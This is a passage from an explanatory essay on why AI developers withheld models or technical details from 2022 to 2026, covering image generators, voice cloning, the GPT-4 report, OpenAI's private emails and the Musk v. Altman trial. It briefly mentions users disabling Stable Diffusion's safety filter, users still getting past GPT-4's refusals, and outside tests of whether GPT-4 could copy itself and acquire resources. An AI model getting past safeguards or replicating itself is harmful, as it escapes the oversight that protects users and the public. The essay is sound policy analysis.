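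Several of these problems are defects as well as dangers. A public tool that drew nearly every doctor as a white man would reinforce a stereotype and also embarrass Google, so the test results are consistent with either motive for withholding it. But Google published the defects itself, which makes avoiding embarrassment a less likely motive. It also had a strong result to publish. Imagen scored 7.27, compared with 10.39 for DALL-E 2, on a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, where lower is better.

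On 22 August 2022, the start-up Stability AI published Stable Diffusion. Willison (2022) wrote that "they released the whole thing", and anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home. It needed 6.9 gigabytes of memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. The licence prohibited uses such as breaking the law or generating false information, but Stability AI could not see what people did on their own computers. The release included a safety filter that was on by default and that users could adjust.

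ActuIA reported that users could also disable the filter, that the model had leaked before its official release, and that people on the forum 4chan had used it to make nude images. OpenAI rejected uploads of realistic faces, blocked attempts to depict public figures and had removed the most explicit images from DALL-E's training data. But anyone who wanted to make a sexual image of a real person could avoid those safeguards by using Stable Diffusion. Kapoor and colleagues later judged such images to be one of the threats to which open models added considerable risk.

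Releasing models openly could also serve a business. According to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator*, the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, spoke of making billions of people more creative. Stability AI also ran its own image service, DreamStudio, planned to offer an API, and later announced $101 million in funding.

| Date in 2022 | Step |
|---|---|
| April | OpenAI previews DALL-E 2 to trusted users |
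| 18 May | OpenAI announces that it will admit up to 1,000 people a week |
| 23 May | Google announces Imagen and withholds it |
| Mid-July | Midjourney, a rival image generator, opens its beta to the public |
| 20 July | OpenAI starts inviting 1 million people and charging for extra images |
| 22 August | Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion |
| 28 September | OpenAI drops the DALL-E waiting list |
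| 2 November | Google previews two limited image demonstrations |
| 3 November | OpenAI offers DALL-E to developers through its API |

OpenAI dropped the DALL-E 2 waiting list 37 days after the release of Stable Diffusion. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) confirms the date. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credited the change to more robust filters and new ways of detecting misuse. VentureBeat pointed instead to the growing number of start-ups, including Midjourney and Stability AI, with more accessible image generators.

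OpenAI had been widening access before August, although the timing also fits a response to competition. In May it had said that it hoped to admit people faster as it gained confidence in its safeguards. The larger change came on 20 July, when OpenAI announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it planned to invite a million people within weeks. At the earlier rate of 1,000 people a week, that would have taken about 19 years. Stable Diffusion's public release was still a month away, so it cannot have caused that change, but Midjourney had opened its beta only days earlier.

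Stable Diffusion may also have weakened the safety case for a waiting list. Once people could generate nearly anything at home, making them wait for a filtered service prevented less harm, so even a company that cared only about misuse might have let them in. OpenAI did not make that argument. Its own explanation would be easier to believe if it had published its filters' error rates for May and September, but the September post gives none. The dates alone don't establish OpenAI's motive, and the private messages in which its leaders discussed Stability AI are better evidence. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2's weights private throughout.

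Google moved more slowly. Its first public demonstrations let users design an imaginary city or a dancing monster (9to5Google, *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos as Google releases short stories co-written*, 2022). Gizmodo called these uses extremely limited, but the limits were consistent with Google's stated concern, because neither demonstration was built around pictures of people. In May 2023, a year after withholding Imagen, Google began to offer a model of that name to business customers. Kurian (2023) mentioned content moderation in the announcement, *At Google I/O, generative AI gets to work*, but did not say whether this was the 2022 model or what Google had done about the biases it had found.

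Google also became less open about its data as it widened access. In 2022 it named LAION-400M as a source of training data and described the dataset's problems, but it did not disclose the training data for Imagen 2, which it launched in December 2023. PetaPixel's *Google’s Latest AI Image Generator Does Text and Logos Too* (2023) suggested that legal uncertainty was the likely reason, and noted that Google offered to protect customers against copyright claims. This is the outlet's inference, but no misuse risk obviously explains the change. Google later decided to replace all Imagen models with its Gemini image models and to shut Imagen down as early as 17 August 2026, according to its *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*.

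### Voice cloning

Shevlane and Dafoe gave cloned voices as one example of a harm that no software update can fix. Between June 2023 and mid-2024, three large developers announced models that could imitate a speaker from a few seconds of audio, and all three restricted them.

Meta was first, in June 2023. Its Voicebox model needed an audio sample only two seconds long. In *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), Meta AI declined to release the model or its code "because of the potential risks of misuse". It published a research paper, audio samples and details of a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech.

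OpenAI's Voice Engine could imitate a speaker from a 15-second audio sample. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) presented it on 29 March as a small-scale preview, though OpenAI had developed it in late 2022 and already used it for the preset voices in its API. Willison (2024), in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, was surprised that those voices also came from 15-second samples, which OpenAI had recorded with professional actors. OpenAI was therefore selling the model's output while withholding the ability to supply a new person's voice. This was a sensible restriction, since a fraudster can't impersonate someone's daughter with an actor's voice.

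According to Maginative's *OpenAI Previews Voice Engine, And Shares Perspective on Synthetic Voice Technology*, OpenAI also called for public education, policies to protect people's voices, better ways to trace where a recording came from, and an end to voice-based authentication for sensitive information. These changes outside the company would reduce the harm from a later release, but OpenAI did not say how much progress would be enough.

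OpenAI's restriction probably prevented only a modest amount of fraud, because people who wanted a cloned voice could get one from other companies. One of them, the start-up ElevenLabs, had reached a valuation of $1.1 billion in January 2024, according to Entrepreneur. OpenAI's caution is more credible because it was giving up sales in a market that investors valued so highly. Legal risk may also have played a part, since Tennessee had just passed a law to protect musicians from AI.

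Microsoft's VALL-E 2, also from 2024, worked from a three-second voice sample and did audibly better with ten seconds. Microsoft called it "purely a research project" and had no plans to turn it into a product or widen public access. It warned that people could use the model to fool voice identification systems or impersonate a specific speaker. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's researchers thought a protocol should be in place before any release, which is closer to a release condition than Meta offered.

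Microsoft's statement that it had no plans to release VALL-E 2 was still on the project's web page in July 2026. In mid-2024 OpenAI still said it had previewed custom voices with a small set of trusted partners, and it is unclear how far it has widened access since. It is also unclear what Meta did with Voicebox after saying only that it would not release the model "at this time".

Meta's justification for withholding Voicebox does poorly on several of the five checks. Meta cited "misuse and unintended harm" but, as The Independent pointed out, named no specific harms. The threat is easy to guess, since anyone with the model and code could clone a voice in private. The Stack contrasted the decision with Mark Zuckerberg's commitment to open-source AI and with Meta's release of its LLaMA language models to researchers four months earlier. This isn't clearly inconsistent, because a company can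 reasonably treat a voice cloner as more dangerous than a text generator, but Meta did not explain why it treated them differently.

Meta set no condition for ending the restriction, and its announcement mentioned no outside test of the risk. The classifier Meta built to recognise speech from Voicebox doesn't substitute for either, because it could protect the public only if people outside Meta obtained Voicebox. Commercial motives don't explain the decision much better, because Meta published the method, which helped competitors, and announced no paid service that a free download would have undercut.

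Google withheld Imagen on safety grounds, and Meta and Microsoft did the same with Voicebox and VALL-E 2. These cases contradict a claim that became common in 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, that no major lab had withheld an announced model for safety reasons since GPT-2. Voice Engine is a partial example, because OpenAI sold some of its output. GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 are weaker examples, because OpenAI gave outside users access from the start and widened it later. The claim is more defensible if it covers only a developer's leading general-purpose language model. Imagen, Voicebox and VALL-E 2 were specialised research projects at the time, and their developers gave up far less by withholding them than they would have by withholding a flagship product.

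## GPT-4 and the report without technical details, 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and sold access to it through its API and ChatGPT subscriptions. It kept the weights private, as it had with GPT-3, but this time it also withheld almost everything about how it had built the model. The 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains the omissions in one sentence. It gives "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons for not disclosing how large the model was or how OpenAI had designed it, which chips and how much computing power the training took, where the training data came from, or how the training worked.

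OpenAI did not name a threat or say which reason applied to which item, so a reader can't tell whether it withheld the number of chips for safety or for competitive reasons. It said it planned to share more technical details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness, but it did not name them or give a date.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

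Three years earlier, OpenAI had published most of this information for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

| Item | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 175 billion parameters, plus the sizes of seven smaller versions | Withheld |
| Architecture | 96 layers, with the width and internal layout of each | "Transformer-style" |
| Hardware | V100 chips in a cluster provided by Microsoft | Withheld |
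| Training compute | About 3.14 × 10²³ operations | Withheld |
| Training data | Five sources, with the size and share of each | Public and licensed data |
| Training settings | Batch size and learning rate for all eight versions | Withheld |

OpenAI even admitted in the GPT-3 paper that a bug had made its filter miss some of the test questions it was meant to remove from the training data, and that retraining the model would have cost too much. It estimated how far the missed questions had inflated the scores, left out the worst-affected results and marked others with an asterisk.

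OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4's design that a specialist would not have guessed. The company said that the model is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that after the main training it adjusted the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the kind they prefer.

OpenAI was much more open about what GPT-4 could do. It reported that the model scored in about the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom tenth. It also published poor results, such as a rating below the fifth percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. A system card described the risks, and OpenAI had engaged more than 50 experts to look for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI had made the model 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden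 requests, though it acknowledged that users could still get past the refusals.

The most technical part of the report concerns predicting GPT-4's performance before the end of training. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. OpenAI trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted a curve to their losses:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, and the loss approaches the floor c. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. OpenAI argued that such forecasts matter for safety because developers can prepare for capabilities they know to expect.

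OpenAI published the graph without revealing how much compute it had used, by setting GPT-4's total at 1 and expressing the other models' compute as fractions of it. A point at one ten-thousandth would stand for 10²⁰ operations if GPT-4 took 10²⁴, or 10²² if it took 10²⁶, and the graph would look the same in both cases. Outsiders could see that the method had worked for OpenAI but could not use the graph to work out the size of the training run.

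### Sutskever's explanations

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, was more specific about the reasons in interviews that week. An hour after the announcement, he declined to tell MIT Technology Review how much bigger GPT-4 was or why it was better, saying, "It's pretty competitive out there" (*GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT—but OpenAI won’t say why*, 2023).

Sutskever also told Fortune that the secrecy was primarily due to competition and that OpenAI didn't want rivals to replicate its work quickly (Kahn, 2023, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*). He said that limiting information about how models were made would become important for safety later, once their abilities could easily do harm.

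The Verge published the fullest account of why OpenAI withheld GPT-4's technical details, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. Sutskever told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to make, and that many companies wanted to make something similar. When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever answered: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing AI was a bad idea if it was going to become extremely powerful, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

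These interviews are good evidence of motive because Sutskever told two publications that profit mattered more than safety for the time being, although stressing public safety would usually be a better way to defend a company's secrecy. His argument about powerful AI also fits the omissions poorly. It is a reason not to give away a dangerous system, but OpenAI had already stopped giving its models away with GPT-3, and the argument doesn't justify withholding the number of chips used to train a model that anyone could now pay to use.

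The change of mind was also less sudden than it sounded, given the founders' private emails from 2016. Not everyone has come to find the case against open-sourcing obvious, either. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted at forthcoming open-source models in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

### What outsiders could not check

The criticism that spread furthest came from Ben Schmidt (2023), a vice president at the data company Nomic AI, in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*. Schmidt objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set. He argued that training data shapes a model's biases, so people need to know about it to decide where they should not use the model. He had little faith in OpenAI's choices because it had used Reddit votes to pick web pages for GPT-2, and he easily found awful material in the public reconstruction of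 that dataset. In his comments to Vincent, he compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car. He would not trust a car that had never trained on snowy roads, and nobody outside OpenAI could find out what was missing from GPT-4's training data. Schmidt also suspected that OpenAI wanted to make copyright suits harder.

Another objection was that test questions in the training data might have inflated GPT-4's exam scores. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discussed Horace He's finding that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 but none out of ten recent easy ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones published before 5 September but none published after 12 September. OpenAI had said that most of the training data ended in September 2021.

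This doesn't undermine OpenAI's own Codeforces result, because OpenAI had used recent contests and reported the low rating they produced. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) wrongly describes OpenAI as having claimed state-of-the-art performance on Codeforces questions. The doubt applies more to exams whose questions can't be sorted by date. OpenAI checked these for overlap by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this would miss a question if its names and numbers had been changed. They couldn't run a better search themselves because they didn't have the training data.

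Outsiders could still learn something about GPT-4's training data. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) collected programming problems published on Codeforces from 2010 to 2023 and mathematical puzzles from Project Euler, and counted how often each appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. GPT-4 did better on problems that appeared there more often, but only if they dated from before September 2021, its training cut-off. If popular problems were simply easier, the pattern should have continued after that date, so this is strong evidence that GPT-4 had seen the older ones in training. The test depended on OpenAI having disclosed the cut-off date.

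Other scientists complained that they could not test claims about GPT-4. One paper had credited the model with a form of general intelligence, but an essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argued that without the training data, nobody could tell whether GPT-4 was reasoning or recalling. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face told Vice, in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, that OpenAI had also hidden the emissions from training and the hours worked by the people who rated answers. Neither figure would obviously help someone misuse the model.

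### Whom the missing details would help

The best safety argument for the omissions is that publishing how a model was built helps developers who take less care. OpenAI discussed this acceleration risk in the system card, where it worried that a race between developers would lower safety standards. It gave the risk as one reason it spent eight months on safety research and testing before the launch.

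There is some evidence that knowing a model's recipe helps rivals. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, said in VentureBeat's *Lightning AI CEO slams OpenAI's GPT-4 paper as masquerading as research* that companies such as Anthropic had replicated many of OpenAI's earlier results because they knew the recipe. He thought OpenAI was now trying to prevent this. But Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote in a tweet quoted by Vice that others with the resources could do what OpenAI was doing, and that the company was only defending its place in the market.

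The omitted details differ in whom they would help:

| Omitted detail | Use to a person misusing GPT-4 | Use to a competitor | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | None | Shows how large a model to build | Helps estimate the energy each answer takes |
| Rest of the architecture | None without the weights | Saves expensive experiments | Slight |
| Hardware | None | Shows which chips are enough, and how many | Helps estimate emissions |
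| Training compute | None | Sets the budget for a copy | Shows how fast developers are scaling up |
| Dataset construction | Slight | Large | Large, for bias, test questions and copyright |
| Training method | Slight | Large | Helps trace the cause of faults |

The misuse column has only two entries other than "none". Somebody who knew exactly which websites OpenAI collected could plant false text on them, hoping a later model would learn it. But OpenAI could have avoided that danger by describing the data in broad categories, with the share of each, as it had for GPT-3. It did describe one step in preparing the data. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a Stanford University research centre's record of the company's disclosures, OpenAI said it had used trained classifiers and a word list to remove inappropriate erotic text.

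OpenAI published an outline of how it had trained GPT-4 to refuse requests, even though such details could help someone get past the refusals. A second copy of GPT-4 graded answers against written rules that distinguished a proper refusal from an evasive one and from an answer with forbidden content, and the grade served as a reward in training. OpenAI therefore disclosed some of the information most relevant to misuse while withholding the number of chips it used, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the concern were misuse.

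Acceleration risk explains the list better, because every omitted item would be somewhat useful to another developer. Those developers could include a government that wanted to train its own model for hacking or propaganda and could afford to use the disclosed methods. But secrecy slows careful developers as much as careless ones. Anthropic, which Falcon gave as an example of a company that had copied OpenAI, also stresses safety.

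OpenAI could also have done more to avoid a race when it launched GPT-4. Before the release, it asked expert forecasters how different launch plans would affect acceleration, and they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would reduce it. OpenAI had already waited eight months and chose to launch. A company mainly worried about acceleration would probably have given the forecast more weight, though OpenAI could reply that it had to balance this risk against the benefits of release.

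Neither kind of risk justifies keeping the details from auditors who agree to keep them secret. OpenAI let one outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources. The group could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version. Its tests could not show whether hiding the compute figure made anyone safer. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for not sharing more. But she worried about the concentration of power and thought independent third parties should have a larger role in such decisions.

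### The same silence at other companies

The day after the launch, Falcon said that Google still published papers others could replicate, even if only a handful of teams had the means. In May 2023, Google withheld the size and architecture of its new language model, PaLM 2. It had published the size of the first PaLM, 540 billion parameters, a year before. In its first report on Gemini, in December 2023, Google gave parameter counts only for the small versions designed to run on phones. Anthropic gave none for its Claude 3 models in March 2024.

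Andres Guadamuz, who studies intellectual property law at the University of Sussex, had predicted this change, telling Fast Company Middle East that non-disclosure of training data was "going to become the standard". It is unclear whether OpenAI's example caused it, because Google and Anthropic were by then competing with OpenAI for customers and had the same commercial reasons to withhold details.

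Meta also disclosed less about its training data in 2023, even though it released its models' weights. In February it had listed the sources of training data for its first LLaMA model and the share of each. When it released Llama 2 in July, it published the weights and parameter counts but said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Roberts and colleagues counted Llama 2 with GPT-4 among the models whose full training data details were not public. In June Willison had written that, apart from loose details in blog posts and papers, he had "no idea" what was in closed models' training data. He contrasted them with Stable Diffusion, for which he had built a tool to search the training images. Preventing misuse is unlikely to be the reason for Meta's omission, because anyone could download Llama 2 and fine-tune it for harmful purposes without knowing where its training text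 came from.

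## OpenAI's private correspondence about openness, 2016 to 2022

Sutskever explained OpenAI's secrecy to reporters in March 2023, and a lawsuit later revealed what he and his colleagues had told each other in private. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He started a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and first sued OpenAI in February 2024. According to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), he accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning a charitable mission and enriching themselves through a for-profit subsidiary. The court exhibits include emails and text messages from as early as 2015, before OpenAI had a name.

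Opposing lawyers chose these exhibits. Musk's side wanted evidence of greed, and OpenAI's wanted to show that Musk had sought control and supported a for-profit company. Axios' *Musk vs. Altman is about what we don't already know* (2026) argued that the verdict mattered less than whether either side could expose damaging information about the other. Remarks about money and rivals are therefore probably over-represented. The correspondence also comes from one company and a handful of its leaders, and reveals little about the researchers who studied misuse. But the writers were trying to persuade each other, not the public, so their emails are better evidence of motive than a company blog post.

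### The emails of January 2016

OpenAI announced its existence on 11 December 2015. Six days later, the blog Slate Star Codex published an essay titled *Should AI Be Open?* It concerned a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves too quickly for people to correct a mistake in its design. If a safe system is also harder to build than an unsafe one, a lab that publishes everything does most of the development work for anyone with enough computers, and a developer who skips the safety work could finish first.

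Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the essay on 2 January 2016. Hassabis had noticed Musk and his colleagues praising open source in interviews. He wrote that open source was no "panacea" for safety, called their approach "actually very dangerous" and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) includes the thread.

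Hassabis had a stake in the answer. Three weeks earlier, Altman had warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to everyone joining OpenAI. If openness attracted researchers to OpenAI, DeepMind would have found hiring easier if OpenAI were less open. But DeepMind could also read whatever OpenAI published, so it isn't obvious that Hassabis was arguing for his own advantage.

Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied without disputing the essay's argument. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk answered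 "Yup" five minutes later, less than an hour after Hassabis had written to him.

OpenAI did not open its first commercial API until June 2020, so Sutskever cannot have devised the safety argument to protect an existing product. But the founders had thought about income. Musk told Altman in November 2015 that the lab should eventually earn more than it spent and keep the surplus in reserve, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

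They had also planned for secrecy before Hassabis wrote. In October 2015 Altman proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. The next month he suggested bylaws requiring the directors to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Sutskever's statement was broader, because "the science" includes research papers that are harmless on their own.

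Sutskever's argument for secrecy was that publishing could give a careless or unscrupulous developer with a great deal of hardware the science it lacked. But he did not say how OpenAI would recognise that it was close enough to AI to stop publishing. His timetable also depends on early research being of little use to someone building the final system. If later discoveries build on earlier ones, research published in 2016 would help the dangerous developer too, and it could not be withdrawn. Sutskever gave recruitment as the reason to share early research anyway.

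Musk thought about recruitment in the same way. When he and Altman drafted OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015, he wrote that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". This resembles the strategy Bostrom described in 2017, in which a lab gains the early benefits of openness and closes later.

The founders were willing to say publicly that OpenAI might become less open. In March 2016 Brockman showed Musk answers he planned to send to a fact-checker at Wired. He wrote that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be "better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk replied, "Sounds good." A researcher considering a job at OpenAI could have learned from such an answer that openness might end. Brockman did not mention in it that openness helped OpenAI hire.

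OpenAI's founders seem to have believed in a safety argument for openness while also valuing what openness did for hiring. In the draft for Wired, Brockman argued that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. In a private email of November 2015, Musk had suggested naming the lab "Freemind", to convey that its digital intelligence would be "freely available to all". TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* therefore went too far when, after the January emails became public in 2024, it called OpenAI's openness "more of a recruiting tactic than a dedication to open source".

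### Competition with Google, 2016 to 2020

In May 2016 Google's policy staff asked to speak to Brockman. They apparently feared that OpenAI would persuade the public that closed-source AI was wrong. Brockman told Musk he would reassure them that OpenAI did not object to companies keeping their work proprietary, and that "we may even generate revenue ourselves one day".

Musk raised a different reason for secrecy in July 2017, after reading an article about AI in China. He wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and suggested continuing as a non-profit until the end of the year, adding a for-profit company for research and hardware in 2018, and starting a government project at an unspecified date. Neither man said what this meant for publishing, but theft would matter little if OpenAI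 published all its research.

Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team whom Musk had since hired at Tesla, made the commercial argument against openness most plainly in January 2018. He wrote to Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise enough to compete seriously with Google. By continuing to do open research, it might be "making things worse" and helping Google for free, since Google could easily copy any advance and use it at a larger scale. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman. Karpathy had also proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow", and Musk called that part "exactly right", according to OpenAI (2024).

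Karpathy's argument depends only on a richer competitor, not on a malicious user or an unsafe system. But OpenAI's leaders considered Google's success a danger in itself. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had written to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create one. For someone who believes this, keeping a discovery from Google protects both the company and the public. The belief is also convenient for OpenAI, because it makes every advantage for the company a gain for safety. In its Charter, published in spring 2018, OpenAI cited only safety and security concerns as reasons to publish less.

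Altman's messages from 2020 help explain why OpenAI licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft. In September Musk posted that the licence seemed "the opposite of open". Altman texted him the next month that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft still seemed the best source of funding with the fewest compromises. He added that OpenAI could still release its work itself and would continue to offer API access to everyone. Musk replied that it was unwise to be, or appear, hypocritical, and that OpenAI should "at least change the name".

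Altman was defending a deal to an unhappy co-founder, so he had reason to stress how badly OpenAI needed the money. Still, that need would explain the exclusivity, because a cloud provider paying for a share in a technology has an obvious interest in keeping it from competitors.

### The open model that Altman proposed in 2022

By the autumn of 2022 OpenAI's leaders were discussing release as a way to compete. Willison (2026) quotes an email that Altman sent to the board on 1 October, 40 days after Stability AI published Stable Diffusion. Altman wanted to create a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to release it soon, before "Stability or someone else" did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

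GPT-3 was far too large to run on a home computer, so instead of publishing it, OpenAI would have had to build a much smaller model that performed about as well. Altman was proposing that the company spend money on a model and then give it away.

Giving a model away can hurt competitors. Suppose an investor is considering a start-up that plans to sell access to a GPT-3-level model. If OpenAI offers a comparable model free, the start-up has to build a better one before it can charge, which would cost more. OpenAI would lose some GPT-3 sales, but it already had a stronger model to sell later. In a deposition quoted by Heath (2026) in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, former board member Helen Toner testified that the directors had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 that summer.

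Altman's proposal is in some tension with OpenAI's case for the API, since the company could not have cut off anyone who misused a model on their own computer. Altman did not mention this problem in the quoted passage, but he referred to "extensive discussions" of open-source strategy, in which the board may have weighed misuse.

One possible safety argument for the plan is that if another developer was about to release such a model anyway, OpenAI's version would have added little risk. That could show that the release was harmless, but not why OpenAI should pay for the model and hurry to be first. Altman might also have hoped that fewer companies would build powerful systems, which would reduce acceleration risk, but a free model would have given many small developers something to build on.

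Other messages from the same month support the competitive reading. Sutskever felt betrayed because Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI, had helped found a rival lab, Inflection. Altman wrote that OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors. Brockman planned to ask one prospective investor whether he would invest on condition that he not back competing developers of large models. Restricting investors is very different from releasing a free model, but both could deprive new labs of money.

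Heath also quotes an exchange between Sutskever and Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, which he dates only to 2022. Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and was "def not going far enough to really hurt stability". Murati wanted as many people as possible to have access to OpenAI's technology. She thought OpenAI was missing a chance to set standards for a fast-growing group of developers, and that reaching them would improve its chances of "maintaining lead, reducing competition". But she wrote that it was "not in line at all with my motivations" to rush something out within weeks, whatever it took, because they had heard that Stability was about to open-source a similar model.

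Neither names the release in the published lines, so the two may have been discussing Altman's language model or something else. The lines do confirm that Stability's plans influenced OpenAI's thinking about what to release and when. This makes it more likely that competition was part of the reason OpenAI dropped the DALL-E 2 waiting list on 28 September, three days before Altman's email. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody mentions the waiting list.

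OpenAI did not release the model that Altman described. After GPT-2, it released no language model with open weights until 2025. ChatGPT's success from November 2022 may have made the plan seem unnecessary, but that is a guess. The October email is therefore evidence only of what Altman was willing to do and why.

Sutskever's private messages support what he told reporters in March 2023 about the importance of competition. He also said then that open-sourcing AI was a bad idea. This is consistent with his wanting to use open source to hurt Stability a few months earlier, if he thought only much more powerful models were dangerous. Competition influenced what he wanted OpenAI to share in both years, but in 2022 it was a reason to release more.

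### The trial of 2026

In his 2024 complaint, Musk alleged that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business*, 2024). He later argued that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a non-profit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered the evidence for this unclear but sufficient for a trial (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026). When she had earlier refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit, she called it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

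OpenAI used the January 2016 emails in its defence in a public statement on 5 March 2024. It wrote that Musk had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's "Yup". The quotation left out the remark about recruitment that came next, though OpenAI published emails along with the statement. The omitted remark did not weaken OpenAI's legal argument, but it made the company's early openness look less principled.

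At trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt confronted Musk with emails in which the other founders discussed making the technology closed-source or earning money from it. Musk said that Altman and others had reassured him (Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits* (2026)). Musk's former chief of staff, Sam Teller, testified that he had not heard of any conditions on the donations.

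Musk's "Yup" is good evidence that he did not expect OpenAI to publish everything forever, but weaker evidence that he accepted what OpenAI later did. Sutskever had proposed withholding science as AI came closer, to keep it from an unscrupulous developer. Musk could have agreed to that and still objected when OpenAI licensed GPT-3 exclusively to one company in return for capital, or withheld technical details of GPT-4 mainly because of competition.

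OpenAI's founding documents might have helped settle what it had promised, but press accounts of their wording are hard to reconcile. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the defence pointed to a public amendment that had removed "open source" from OpenAI's certificate. But the December 2015 articles, as quoted by The Verge, promise only to "distribute" the technology for the public benefit "when applicable" and don't mention open source. The quoted text may come from a later version. Either way, "when applicable" gives OpenAI a lot of discretion.

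According to KTVU, the defence also said that OpenAI was not open source because it did not want to accelerate competitors' progress. That could mean concern about the risks of faster AI development or ordinary business rivalry, and KTVU's report gives no further explanation.

Savitt then asked Musk whether his own company, xAI, had made the advanced versions of its language model, Grok, open source. "No, but it will," Musk answered, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a live report on the case. The Mendocino Voice also reported testimony that xAI had not open-sourced its most current models. In her closing argument, another OpenAI lawyer, Sarah Eddy, said that if Musk really believed AGI had to come from an open-source non-profit, he would have set up xAI as one.

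This was an effective attack on Musk's sincerity, but it had little to do with what OpenAI had promised its donors. Any openness OpenAI owed them did not depend on whether Musk practised it himself. Musk's answer also left him free to open each model after xAI had built a better one, when the company would lose much less by giving it away.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were two to three years, depending on the claim, and he had publicly complained about the GPT-3 licence in September 2020, more than three years before he first sued. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the claims were dismissed as too late, the verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had ever owed anyone a duty to be open, or whether safety would have excused it from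 that duty.

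## Unpublished research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

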